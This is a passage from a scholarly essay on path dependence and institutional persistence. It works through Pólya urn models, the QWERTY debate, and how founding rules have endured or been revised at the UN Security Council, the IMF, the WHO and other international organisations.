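Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes two meanings of "path dependence." Some scholars mean only that earlier events affect later ones. Pierson uses the term only when each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. The German law affected later events, since Merkel's government could return to it in 2011, but it was not path-dependent in Pierson's sense because it had not become hard to overturn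 by 2010.

### The Pólya urn

Pierson illustrates the narrower meaning with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Mathematicians call this a Pólya process.

At the start, the chance of drawing red is one half. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red rises to two thirds. If the first ball is black, the chance falls to one third. By the thousandth draw the urn holds 1,001 balls. Suppose 600 of them are red, or 59.94%. Another red ball raises the share to 59.98%, and another black one lowers it to 59.88%. No single draw at this stage can move the share by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

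The share therefore settles down, but nobody can predict where. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) calculates that the chance of drawing three balls of a given colour and then one of the other is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. Drawing the odd ball first gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Four different orders produce three reds and one black, so the chance of that result is 4/20, or one fifth. In general, after *n* draws, every number of reds from zero to *n* is equally likely. The final share is therefore as likely to be near 5% red as near 50% or 95%.

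Early luck soon becomes hard to overcome. If the first three balls are red, black has a 1 in 16 chance of ending up with the majority, and if the first ten are red, the chance falls to 1 in 2,048.

The urn can settle at any mixture of colours, whereas a country usually has to choose one constitution or one electoral law. Pierson thinks a model with only two possible end points probably describes many path-dependent social processes better. One such model is Arthur's island, where everyone ends up driving on the same side of the road.

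A stable result also does not prove that the early draws mattered. Page describes a second urn in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but drawing brown adds far more balls than drawing maroon does. Brown always takes over eventually. Someone who saw only the full urn might think brown won because of lucky early draws, although it would have won anyway. Capoccia and Kelemen make a similar argument about the European Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964. The rulings lasted, but Capoccia and Kelemen think the Court would have reached them sooner or later.

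### Powerful people and small accidents

Capoccia and Kelemen stress that during political openings, a few people's decisions count for far more than everyone else's. Pierson's urn model leaves this out because every draw adds exactly one ball.

A decree from a powerful ruler is like adding a thousand black balls to the urn at once. If the urn held 600 red balls out of 1,001, the red share would fall from 60% to 30%, even though an ordinary draw would by then have almost no effect. Path dependence may still explain what happens after the decree, as people adapt to it, but the path begins with a decision that historians can trace to particular people.

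### Four reasons why institutions last

One reason is that people invest in the rules they have. Page gives the example of American health insurance, drawing on research by the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal gave Americans public pensions but not health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls meant to hold down inflation stopped employers from attracting scarce workers with higher pay, so many offered health cover instead. Workers and unions came to expect it, and hospitals and insurers organised themselves around firms as customers. When Congress reformed health insurance in 2010, it built on employer cover rather than replacing it.

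Pierson thinks the common term for such investments, "sunk costs", is misleading, because economists use it for money that is already gone and should not affect the next decision. An insurer's contracts with employers still bring in money every year, which it would lose if the country switched to another system.

The order of events also mattered in this case. If Roosevelt had won public health insurance before the wage controls, employers would have had much less reason to offer their own. Order doesn't matter in the same way for the urn, as Page points out, because drawing three reds and a black leaves it in the same state whichever came first.

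People also gain from doing what others do. A voter or donor has little reason to back a party that nobody else supports. Founding a party is expensive, but people join an existing one partly because they expect others to stay. Pierson uses this to explain the frozen party systems that Lipset and Rokkan described. He also cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or 0.5% for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it after at least a century. The count includes only groups that had already succeeded, and it cannot show that coordination kept them going.

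Those who gain power during an opening can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Mahoney describes a cycle in which an institution strengthens one group, which then expands the institution and becomes stronger still. When Hitler took office in January 1933, his cabinet contained only two other Nazis. In March he pushed through a law that let the cabinet legislate without parliament, and by July he had banned every other party. A few conservatives could have kept him out of office in January by refusing to deal with him, but by summer they could hardly have removed him without the president and the army.

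Finally, people may come to think that an institution is right. Roosevelt financed public pensions through contributions from workers and employers. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, report Alan Jacobs's finding that he first chose this method to stop populist politicians from expanding the pensions recklessly. Long after that threat had passed, the contributions helped protect the programme from conservative cuts, probably in part because people who had paid in for decades thought they had earned their pensions. Jacobs considers this protection unforeseen, but Roosevelt may have partly intended it, since he reportedly said in 1941 that he had wanted the contributions so that no politician could ever scrap the programme.

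Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, finds that Mahoney's account of legitimacy does not explain why people disadvantaged by a rule would come to approve of it. He suggests that obeying a rule can lead people to approve of it, as well as the other way around. He also argues that a new rule does not automatically start any of these processes, and that other pressures may undermine the rule at the same time.

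### The dispute over the keyboard

In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that people sometimes keep an arrangement that serves them badly, using the QWERTY keyboard as his example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. On David's account, this kept a better layout from replacing it. The keyboard became the standard example of path dependence.

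The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think there is only weak evidence that the rival layout was better. If they are right, QWERTY may have lasted because nobody had much to gain from replacing it.

Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general argument in 1995, which Pierson summarises. People sometimes choose an inferior option because nobody could have known at the time that another was better, and Liebowitz and Margolis do not think it reasonable to call that inefficient. The important case, for them, is one in which people could have known about a better option and still got stuck with a worse one. They argue that this is rare in markets, because investors can profit from backing an option that pays off only in the long run. The owner of a much better keyboard, for example, could pay for typists' retraining and recover the cost from later sales.

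Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing a technology, but much less for political institutions. Nobody can patent a better constitution and recover the cost of persuading a country to adopt it. A badly run ministry seldom loses customers to a competitor. Voters often cannot tell which of many rules caused a bad result, and a politician may have left office before a reform brings benefits. Many political systems also make rules harder to change than to keep.

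The keyboard is therefore a poor test of whether political choices last. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right, typists kept using QWERTY, and the dispute is about whether they lost anything by it. Pierson's reply suggests that a plan's quality does little to help it last, which is uncomfortable for people who prepare plans. A government may hurriedly adopt a bad plan that lasts for decades, and opponents may repeal a good one before its benefits are visible.

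### Changing an institution without replacing it

Early research on critical junctures tended to treat institutions as either stable or in sudden upheaval. Hogan (2019), in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, objects that most crises lead to continuity or small changes. Small changes can also add up without a crisis. Mahoney, whose 2000 article helped develop the theory of path dependence, and Kathleen Thelen later studied how this happens. They build on Thelen's earlier book with Wolfgang Streeck and distinguish four kinds of gradual change. They expect the kind of change to depend on how easily an institution's defenders can block it and how much freedom officials have in interpreting or enforcing the institution's rules.

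| Kind of change | What happens | Example | Can defenders block change? | Freedom to interpret or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new rules beside the old ones | European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, but added voluntary private ones | Yes | Low |
| Drift | Circumstances change and nobody updates the rules | Japan's Liberal Democrats left rural areas with too many seats as voters moved to the cities | Yes | High |
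| Conversion | People use the old rules for a new purpose | New leaders turned the YMCA from a mainly religious mission into a broader community organisation | No | High |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones, sometimes slowly | Market institutions in China competed with state control and gradually eroded it | No | Low |

Displacement can also be sudden, as in a revolution. The other three are harder to notice because the original rules remain in force. Japan's electoral districts also show how power and drift can work together. The Liberal Democrats benefited from the outdated districts, and their parliamentary majority let them leave those districts unchanged.

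The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American law against discrimination at work, is an example of conversion. The provision that created it nearly failed in Congress in 1964, and the compromise that passed was so weak that the commission could not at first sue employers. But its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges interpreted the law broadly. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that a hiring requirement unrelated to the job could be illegal if it excluded far more black applicants than white ones, even if the employer had not meant to discriminate. Mahoney and Thelen, who take the case from Robert Lieberman, conclude that a weak rule became the basis of one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

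The case fits their scheme a little awkwardly. They expect conversion where defenders of the existing rules cannot block change. Opponents of civil rights laws had a great deal of power to block change in Congress, but much less power over the courts and the commission's staff. The table is therefore more useful if one asks where opponents can block change, not only whether they can.

Officials can also use their discretion to weaken a rule. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the principle behind the 1971 ruling, although Congress had written that principle into law in 1991.

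### Rules that never take hold

People seldom adapt to a rule they do not expect to last, so the institutions that Levitsky and Murillo call weak stay easy to overturn. Argentina's constitution, for example, lets Supreme Court judges serve as long as they behave well. Juan Perón's supporters in Congress removed most of them in 1947, and the military government that overthrew him dismissed the court in 1955. Further changes of government brought new courts in 1966, 1973, 1976 and 1983.

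A lawyer in Buenos Aires had little reason to expect judges to keep their posts, and an incoming president could cite earlier governments that had replaced the court. That habit probably became harder to give up, even though the written rule became no harder to break. Institutional weakness can therefore be path-dependent even when the rules are not.

Entire forms of government can be just as unsettled. Bernhard's *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* considers countries where one opening follows another and people repeatedly reverse their earlier choices. After the 1789 Revolution, for example, France became a republic in 1792, an empire in 1804, a monarchy again in 1814, a republic again in 1848 and an empire again in 1852. Each government had supporters, but its defeated rivals also kept enough supporters to try again.

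An urn model in Page's article fits this pattern better than Pierson's does. Whenever someone draws a red ball, they add a black one, and when they draw a black ball, they add a red one. Each draw of one colour therefore makes the other more likely next time, and the shares move back towards half. Page suggests that the same can happen in politics when one side's victory mobilises its opponents.

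The French cycle ended in 1875 with a few short constitutional laws that few people admired. The National Assembly passed them because the monarchists, who had dominated it since 1871, could not agree on a king. An amendment that implied a lasting republic won by one vote. Many monarchists accepted the laws as a stopgap, but the republicans won the next elections. In 1877 President Patrice de MacMahon dissolved the lower house, and the republicans won the election that followed. No later president of the Third Republic used the power of dissolution, though it remained in the laws, and the regime lasted until 1940.

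### After a government adopts a plan

Someone who prepares a plan can ask who would want to undo it and what they would lose by doing so. The ordinary Pólya urn is a reasonable model when many people of roughly equal influence choose separately and each gains from choosing what others choose, as with a technical standard. Where a few people decide and can enforce their decision, their choice matters most at first, and path dependence explains only what comes later. If opponents cannot repeal the plan but officials have wide discretion, the struggle is likely to shift to how the plan is interpreted and enforced. Where each new government replaces its predecessor's rules, or the losers stay strong enough to force another opening, the plan may not last long enough for anyone to adapt to it.

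These differences affect the invented calculation about a new agency, in which a group with a full plan had a 6.75% chance of seeing it adopted within ten years. If an adopted plan has a 50% chance of surviving its first decade, the chance of lasting success is about 3.4%. Raising the chance of survival to 80% would bring that figure to 5.4%, a larger gain than the group could make by raising the chance that its plan is available from 90% to 100%. A plan that the government repeals after two years would also score poorly on the length term of Capoccia and Kelemen's formula.

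Germany's two nuclear phase-outs show how closing plants can make a decision harder to reverse. By October 2010 only two reactors had closed under the law of 2002. The other 17 were still running, and parliament could extend their lives with a vote. After the second decision, eight reactors closed in 2011 and the rest by 2023, and their owners have begun to dismantle them. The second law may be no harder to repeal than the first, but a government that wanted nuclear power again would now also have to find companies willing to restore old plants or build new ones.

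Drafters can give people a reason to defend a plan, and they can also include early steps that are hard to undo. Such steps also make mistakes harder to correct, which is a serious drawback when a government adopts a plan in a crisis, because it may understand the problem poorly. Mistakes in the founding rules of international organisations are hard to correct too, because changing the rules often requires most or all members to agree.

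A group may also have to decide whether to accept a much weaker version of its plan. The American commission and the French laws of 1875 suggest that a modest law can become far more important over time. These cases are not typical, however, because historians have more reason to study weak laws that became strong than the many that stayed weak. A weak law can also reduce the pressure for a better one. The American law allowed workers to file complaints and, if the commission could not settle them, to sue their employers. This gave judges a steady supply of cases, much as Article 177 did for the European Court, and a group could look for a similar provision in any compromise.

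## How founding rules persist in international organizations

Germany's parliament overturned the first nuclear phase-out with an ordinary vote, but no parliament can change the charter of an international organisation that way. The charter is usually a treaty, and under the general law of treaties an amendment binds only the states that accept it. That would be unworkable for many rules, since a council cannot have eleven seats for some members and fifteen for others. Most charters therefore specify how many members must agree before a change binds everyone.

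The governments that write this procedure know which of the other rules favour them. A state that has bargained for a special seat will want protection against losing it later, and will probably get that protection if the others need its signature. Hanrieder (2014), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, calls the resulting process "power-driven path dependence." It resembles Mahoney's cycle, in which an institution strengthens the group that benefits from it, but here reformers often add to that group's power themselves, because they need its cooperation and must make further concessions to get it.

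### The Security Council

The veto in the United Nations Security Council began as a restriction on an older, broader veto. In the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, most decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block them. When the American, British and Soviet governments planned the UN in 1944, they wanted only the great powers to have a veto, but they disagreed about whether a state could use it in a dispute of its own. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled this at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member could veto anything except procedural decisions. If it was party to a dispute, it would have to abstain when the Council voted on how to settle the dispute peacefully, but it could still veto the use of force against itself.

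Smaller states attacked the proposed Security Council veto at the San Francisco conference in spring 1945. Australia proposed removing the veto from decisions on peaceful settlement and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers had made clear that there would be no UN without the veto, and most other governments preferred a Council with vetoes to no Council. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States became the permanent members.

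Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment must be adopted by two-thirds of all members in the General Assembly and then ratified by two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, that means 129 votes and 129 ratifications. Any one of the five can therefore block a change to its veto power. If each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a reform, all five would accept it only about a third of the time.

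UN members have enlarged the Security Council once. By 1963 decolonisation had helped to raise UN membership from 51 to more than 110, and that December the General Assembly voted to increase the number of elected Council members from six to ten. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, which came into force in August 1965. They probably did not want to offend dozens of new states over a change that barely reduced their own power, since it left the veto and the permanent seats alone.

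Later attempts to enlarge the UN Security Council have failed, usually before the permanent members had to decide whether to ratify anything. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed six new permanent seats. Regional rivals such as Italy, Pakistan and South Korea opposed them, the African Union wanted new permanent members to have the veto immediately, and the proposal never came to a vote. Governments have negotiated in the General Assembly since 2009. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they promised a more representative Council and made correcting Africa's lack of a permanent seat a priority, but they did not agree on which countries would gain seats or whether those countries would have a veto. As of 2026 the Council still has fifteen members, including the same five permanent ones.

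Article 108 is therefore only part of the explanation. Reformers have had detailed plans for decades but have not agreed on one, and as long as they disagree, the permanent members can praise enlargement without having to ratify it.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council now match the distribution of power less closely than they once did. Lipscy points out in *Renegotiating the World Order* that Japan has outranked France and Britain on one widely cited index of national power since about the 1970s. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2% and Russia 1.6%. China has since become the second-largest contributor, so its share of the budget is no longer an argument against its seat.

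Governments have changed the UN Security Council's practice where they could do so without amending the UN Charter. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long allowed a decision to pass when one of them abstains. The Charter also still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, but the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

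### Votes in the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, which largely determines how much it pays in, how much it can normally borrow and how many votes it has. Raymond Mikesell, an economist at the US Treasury, devised the first quota formula in 1943, while American officials were preparing for the Bretton Woods conference:

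quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X ÷ Y)

Y is national income, R is reserves of gold and dollars, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports, and X is average exports. Take a country with a national income of 100, reserves of 5, imports of 12, export variation of 3 and exports of 10. The first bracket comes to 3.75 and the second to 1.1, and multiplying them gives a quota of about 4.1.

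Mikesell later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him what the seemingly neutral formula should produce. The United States was to have the largest quota, at about $2.9 billion, followed by Britain with its colonies at about half that, then the Soviet Union and then China. Mikesell tried different weights until the results fitted. The governments at Bretton Woods then bargained over the figures and settled on $2.75 billion for the United States, $1.3 billion for Britain, $1.2 billion for the Soviet Union and $0.55 billion for China.

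The International Monetary Fund must review its members' quotas at least every five years, but changing them requires 85% of all votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. Amending the Fund's founding treaty requires the approval of three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block either kind of change alone.

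The International Monetary Fund originally required 80% of the votes to change quotas or amend its articles, and the United States, with about a third of the votes, could block either. Governments raised the threshold to 85% for quota changes in 1969 and for amendments in 1978. European governments wanted the higher threshold in 1969 so that they could block decisions together, but it also let the United States keep its veto after its share fell below 20%. The American share has roughly halved since the 1940s, but the United States can still block the same decisions.

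In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas and to shift more than six percentage points of quota share to underrepresented members, which would move China up to third place. The quota increase depended on an amendment to the treaty, so it could not take effect without the United States. The Obama administration had negotiated the reform, but Congress delayed it for about five years, approving it only in December 2015. It came into force the following month. The sixteenth general review, which the governors concluded in December 2023, was less ambitious. They agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which would leave members' shares the same.

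The founders' advantage has also lasted a long time for countries other than the United States. Lipscy compared the G7 countries' voting shares with their shares of the world economy and found that Germany, Italy and Japan, which lost the Second World War, remained underrepresented for more than half a century afterward.

### The regional offices of the World Health Organization

Reformers at the World Health Organization (WHO) have tried and failed to make members follow the founding rules as written.

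The WHO has six regional organisations, each with its own director and committee of member states. They run most of the WHO's work in individual countries with little control from headquarters in Geneva. Hanrieder finds this degree of autonomy unique among UN agencies. Evaluators have complained for decades that the regional offices use up scarce money, allocate it for political reasons and cooperate poorly with headquarters and one another.

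The WHO's regional structure goes back to an older body, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which had served as the health agency of most American states since 1902. In 1946 Britain, France, the United States and Yugoslavia each prepared a draft constitution for the WHO. The British and French wanted regional offices that would only report on epidemics and give advice. The Americans wanted offices under Geneva's control everywhere except in the Americas, where the existing bureau would remain autonomous.

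Members of the bureau made up 20 of the 51 delegations at the founding conference, and they blocked every attempt to dissolve it. Under the compromise in Article 54 of the WHO's constitution, the bureau would be integrated "in due course" and by mutual consent. The other regional offices were to be integral parts of the WHO from the start, and its Executive Board would appoint their directors in agreement with the regional committees.

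The drafters expected enough countries to ratify the WHO constitution within months, but it took nearly two years, partly because of the Cold War. During the delay, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau advised its members not to ratify until it had a deal with the WHO, and its director, Fred Soper, raised money to make the bureau too large to absorb. The WHO had only a small interim commission to negotiate for it, and the commission gave in. The bureau became the WHO's office for the Americas but kept its independence. The five new regional offices then copied it by choosing their own directors, whom the WHO's Executive Board simply confirmed.

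The American draft came closest to this result, but it did not provide for five other autonomous offices. Having a draft mattered less than having an organisation with staff, money and twenty loyal governments. This is evidence against the strong preparation claim, at least if preparation means having a written proposal.

Once the regional directors controlled the budgets, governments that needed assistance had a reason to defend those directors. New Zealand in 1956, Australia in 1958 and Ireland in 1964 proposed giving the central bodies a real say in choosing regional directors, and all three proposals failed. In the 1970s the WHO's director-general, Halfdan Mahler, wanted to move resources from expensive hospitals to basic local care. He needed the regional offices to carry out the policy, so he tried to win them over by giving their directors control over their budgets and most of their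 staff. The directors did little for his reform. In 1987 he complained that members too often treated decentralisation as "a blank cheque for pocket money." The American member of the Board, whose country contributed more than any other, joined the member from Guyana in proposing stronger central control, but the Board could not agree.

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, tried again after becoming director-general in 1998. She replaced nearly all the senior staff in Geneva and introduced a single budget for the whole organisation. The regional offices hardly cooperated with it, and she left after one term. In 2010 a later director-general, Margaret Chan, gave the regional directors power over their most senior appointments as well.

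The WHO fits Pierson's narrow meaning of path dependence better than the Security Council does. The Council's five permanent members have kept a privilege, whereas the WHO's regional directors have gained power in the course of successive reforms, so each attempt to control them has started from a weaker position.

Hanrieder qualifies this by noting that no coalition of major powers had threatened to leave the WHO over its regional structure. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would withdraw a year later, but its stated complaints concerned the Covid-19 pandemic, political influence and the size of its dues. Its departure is therefore a weak test of whether the regional offices could survive opposition from a determined group of donors.

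### How many organisations die

Members who cannot change an organisation's rules can still abandon the organisation, and this happens more often than many scholars have assumed. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) compiles data on 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Their average age at death was 23 years, and 22% of the deaths came within ten years of founding.

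The number of deaths depends on whether successions and mergers count. In 61 cases a successor replaced the organisation, as the UN replaced the League, and in 40 the organisation merged with another or became part of one. Members dissolved 58 organisations outright, and 48 faded away through inactivity. Without the successions and mergers, 117 organisations died, or about 21%, so organisations are not immortal. But when successions and mergers are included, governments carried on some of the work under new rules in nearly half the deaths.

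Of the organisations with global membership, 28% died, compared with 41% of the regional ones. Large organisations died less often than small ones, though this may be partly because failing organisations lose members. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones. The organisations whose founding rules matter most are therefore among the least likely to disappear.

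International organisations are more likely to die around upheavals. About 29% of existing organisations died in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In a later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni again found that outside shocks were a leading cause of death. Governments also founded many new organisations just after each world war. For large international bodies, then, the best chance to write new founding rules has often come when a war destroyed the old organisation.

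### Organisations that survive without functioning

Some organisations survive without doing much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed for at least free trade among their members. Gray estimated how much the members should trade given their size, distance apart and features such as a shared language. An organisation was alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if it was inactive. Counted across the years, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

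Trade is a rough measure of whether an organisation works, because war or poor roads can hold trade down whatever the secretariat does. Gray acknowledges that her measure can also miss organisations that have moved into other work. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little in trade but built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. The 38% is best read as the share of organisations that did not achieve their original economic purpose.

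Her explanation also involves a founding choice. Zombies were more common where the secretariat had little independence and where it was in a city few officials wanted to live in. She measured how undesirable a city was by the extra pay the US State Department gives its staff for working there. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the Guyanese prime minister's part in founding it, when Guyana was about as prosperous as its neighbours. The country later became one of the poorest in the hemisphere, and the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts. None of the founders intended this, but a minor provision became harmful because circumstances changed.

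An inactive organisation can still be useful. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) describes how the United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. The organisation lost its main purpose when the aid ran out, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which compares and coordinates economic policy. Without regular meetings, they would have had to negotiate a new forum first.

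### Do rules last because they still work?

Path dependence seems to explain the persistence of founding rules fairly well, but a rule may also last because members still want it. In 2001, Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued that states choose an organisation's features to solve particular problems of cooperation, an approach they called rational design. The right design depends on how hard agreements are to enforce, how much members disagree over dividing the benefits, how many members there are and how uncertain they are about one another and the future. On this view, the design should stay the same as long as the problem does, and members should revise it when the problem changes.

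Rational design partly explains the Security Council's veto. The veto prevents the UN from going to war with a great power and gives the great powers a reason to remain members. Those purposes are as important now as in 1945, but they do not explain why the same five states still have the veto, since Japan or India might now have a better claim than France or Britain. The risk of more frequent deadlock is a reasonable argument against adding a sixth veto, but it does not explain why no state can replace the weakest of the five. Article 108 explains this, because the state that would lose its seat would have to ratify the change.

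The best evidence against rational design comes from failed attempts to change a rule. Hanrieder therefore compared what the WHO's founders and reformers wanted with what they got, and then followed the attempts to reverse the result. Regional autonomy went well beyond the constitution that governments had just negotiated, so they had not simply designed it. It then survived several attempts to reduce it, including one that the largest donor supported.

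The many governments that received assistance found the regional structure a convenient source of money. The case shows that a rule can persist without serving the organisation's common purposes, as long as those who benefit from it can block change.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures offer some support for both path dependence and rational design. Technical organisations were more likely than others to merge or be replaced by a successor, and she suggests that many needed a reorganisation that ordinary procedures could not deliver. If so, their founding rules were as hard to change as path dependence predicts, but governments eventually got a better design by starting again, as rational design predicts.

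### What members can do elsewhere

Lipscy thinks an organisation's rules change faster when its members have good outside options, meaning other ways to get what it provides. A dissatisfied member can then credibly threaten to leave or to spend its money elsewhere, which gives the others a reason to compromise. The old rules can last when members lack such options, because their threats aren't credible.

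Lipscy tested this in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) by comparing the International Monetary Fund with the World Bank. Governments created both at Bretton Woods, with nearly the same members and similar systems of weighted votes. They differ mainly in what they do. Many governments, charities and banks can finance a dam or a school, so a country unhappy with the World Bank can give aid in other ways. Lipscy thinks a single worldwide lender is better suited to financial crises because it can monitor the whole financial system, raise large sums quickly and take the blame for unpopular loan conditions.

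In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, demanded votes to match its economic size in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and threatened to withhold contributions. Lipscy reports that it achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank. If entrenched voting rules were the whole explanation, Japan should have made roughly equal progress in both. The comparison therefore favours an explanation based on members' outside options over simple path dependence, although it covers only two organisations. The United States may also have guarded its position in the Fund more closely because it cared more about financial crises.

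The WHO is harder to explain with Lipscy's theory. Donors can easily give their money to its many competitors or directly to governments. The theory implies that this should have made the WHO flexible, but its regional structure barely changed. One possible reason is that donors who can easily go elsewhere may not bother to fight for reform, so the recipients and regional directors, who have more to lose, face less opposition.

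Leaving is also an unreliable way to force change. Brazil left the League of Nations in 1926 after failing to win a permanent seat on its Council, and it never returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1984, after the organisation refused to give large contributors more say. American officials expected the withdrawal to speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999, and the United States stayed out for nearly twenty years. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* is somewhat more encouraging, finding that a region's dominant state often returns to an organisation it has left, in many cases after reforms.

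The theories are easier to combine than their disagreements suggest. Founding rules determine who can refuse a change, and the alternatives to the organization affect how much a member loses by refusing. Neither depends much on how good the proposed reform is. A well-drafted plan for IMF quotas can still fail if it reduces the American share below 15%, because the United States can refuse it and the other members have no comparable lender to turn to.

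### Clauses that make revision easier

Drafters can also make later change easier, and three kinds of clause are common enough to compare.

| Clause | How it works | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The treaty ends unless members renew it | European Coal and Steel Community, founded for fifty years | It expired in 2002, and the European Community took over its work |
| Review conference | Members have to meet at a set time to consider changes | International Criminal Court | In 2010 members agreed on a definition of the crime of aggression |
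| Majority amendment | A large majority can bind all members | Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Members have repeatedly brought forward the dates for ending production |

Under most charters, the old rules stay in force if members cannot agree to change them, which suits those who benefit from them. If a treaty is about to expire, those members need the others' consent to keep it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used the 1995 decision to obtain new promises on disarmament and a nuclear test ban. But they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, so they could not bargain over its renewal again.

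Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that of 218 international organisations that had ended, only four did so because their charters had an expiry date. One was the Coal and Steel Community, whose end in 2002 caused little disruption because the main European institutions had been running it for decades. Few charters include expiry clauses, and members can renew an expiring treaty on better terms, so the low number does not show that the clauses are useless.

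A review conference guarantees discussion but not change. The UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider holding one in 1955. Members agreed to hold it at an appropriate time and have never done so. Even if they had, all five permanent members of the Security Council would have had to ratify any changes to the Charter. The International Criminal Court's members did reach agreement at their review conference, but the court could not act on the crime they added, aggression, until 2018, and then only under narrow conditions that protect the citizens of states outside the court.

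Allowing a majority to amend founding rules is the most direct way to make them easier to change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by the end of the century. Its parties can tighten the schedule for any chemical already covered by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries, and the decision binds all parties. In 1990 they agreed to end nearly all use by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. In practice the parties have reached these decisions by consensus, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has more reason to compromise. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it.

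The procedure probably worked partly because it covered only the schedule. Governments that would never let a majority rewrite a whole treaty may let it change the dates, especially when scientists keep finding that the problem is worse than they thought. The founders of a new international body on artificial intelligence, or any other fast-changing subject, may have a better chance of getting a few technical rules that are easy to change than a whole charter that is easy to amend.

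These clauses can also fail when members dislike the change they agreed to. Under the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the European Commission was to have fewer commissioners than member countries from 2014, unless governments unanimously decided otherwise. A smaller Commission would have been more efficient, but no government wanted to risk losing its commissioner, and in 2013 they agreed to keep one for each country.

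## Four prepared plans and what became of them

The two claims about preparation can be tested against four attempts to write international rules after a shock: the monetary agreement at Bretton Woods in 1944, the American plan to control atomic energy in 1946, the trade charter that governments negotiated between 1946 and 1948, and the conventions on nuclear accidents that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. These cases are worth comparing because they ended so differently. They are not a sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often prepared plans succeed.

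### Two plans for the world's money

In the 1930s governments devalued their currencies against one another, rationed foreign exchange and retreated into trading blocs. The Second World War made it possible to replace these arrangements, because Britain came to depend on American supplies and both governments expected to rebuild the world economy afterwards. *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* (Ikenberry, 1993) describes the years around 1945 as a breakpoint, when everyone expected a new order without knowing what it would be.

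The British and American treasuries both had plans ready. John Maynard Keynes, then advising the British Treasury, drafted his proposal for an International Clearing Union in the autumn of 1941. That December the American Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked Harry Dexter White for a memorandum on an international stabilisation fund, and White had a plan by early 1942. Both men wanted stable exchange rates and fewer currency controls. They also wanted countries with a trade deficit to get short-term credit, so that these countries would not have to cut spending and put people out of work, but they disagreed about who should provide the credit.

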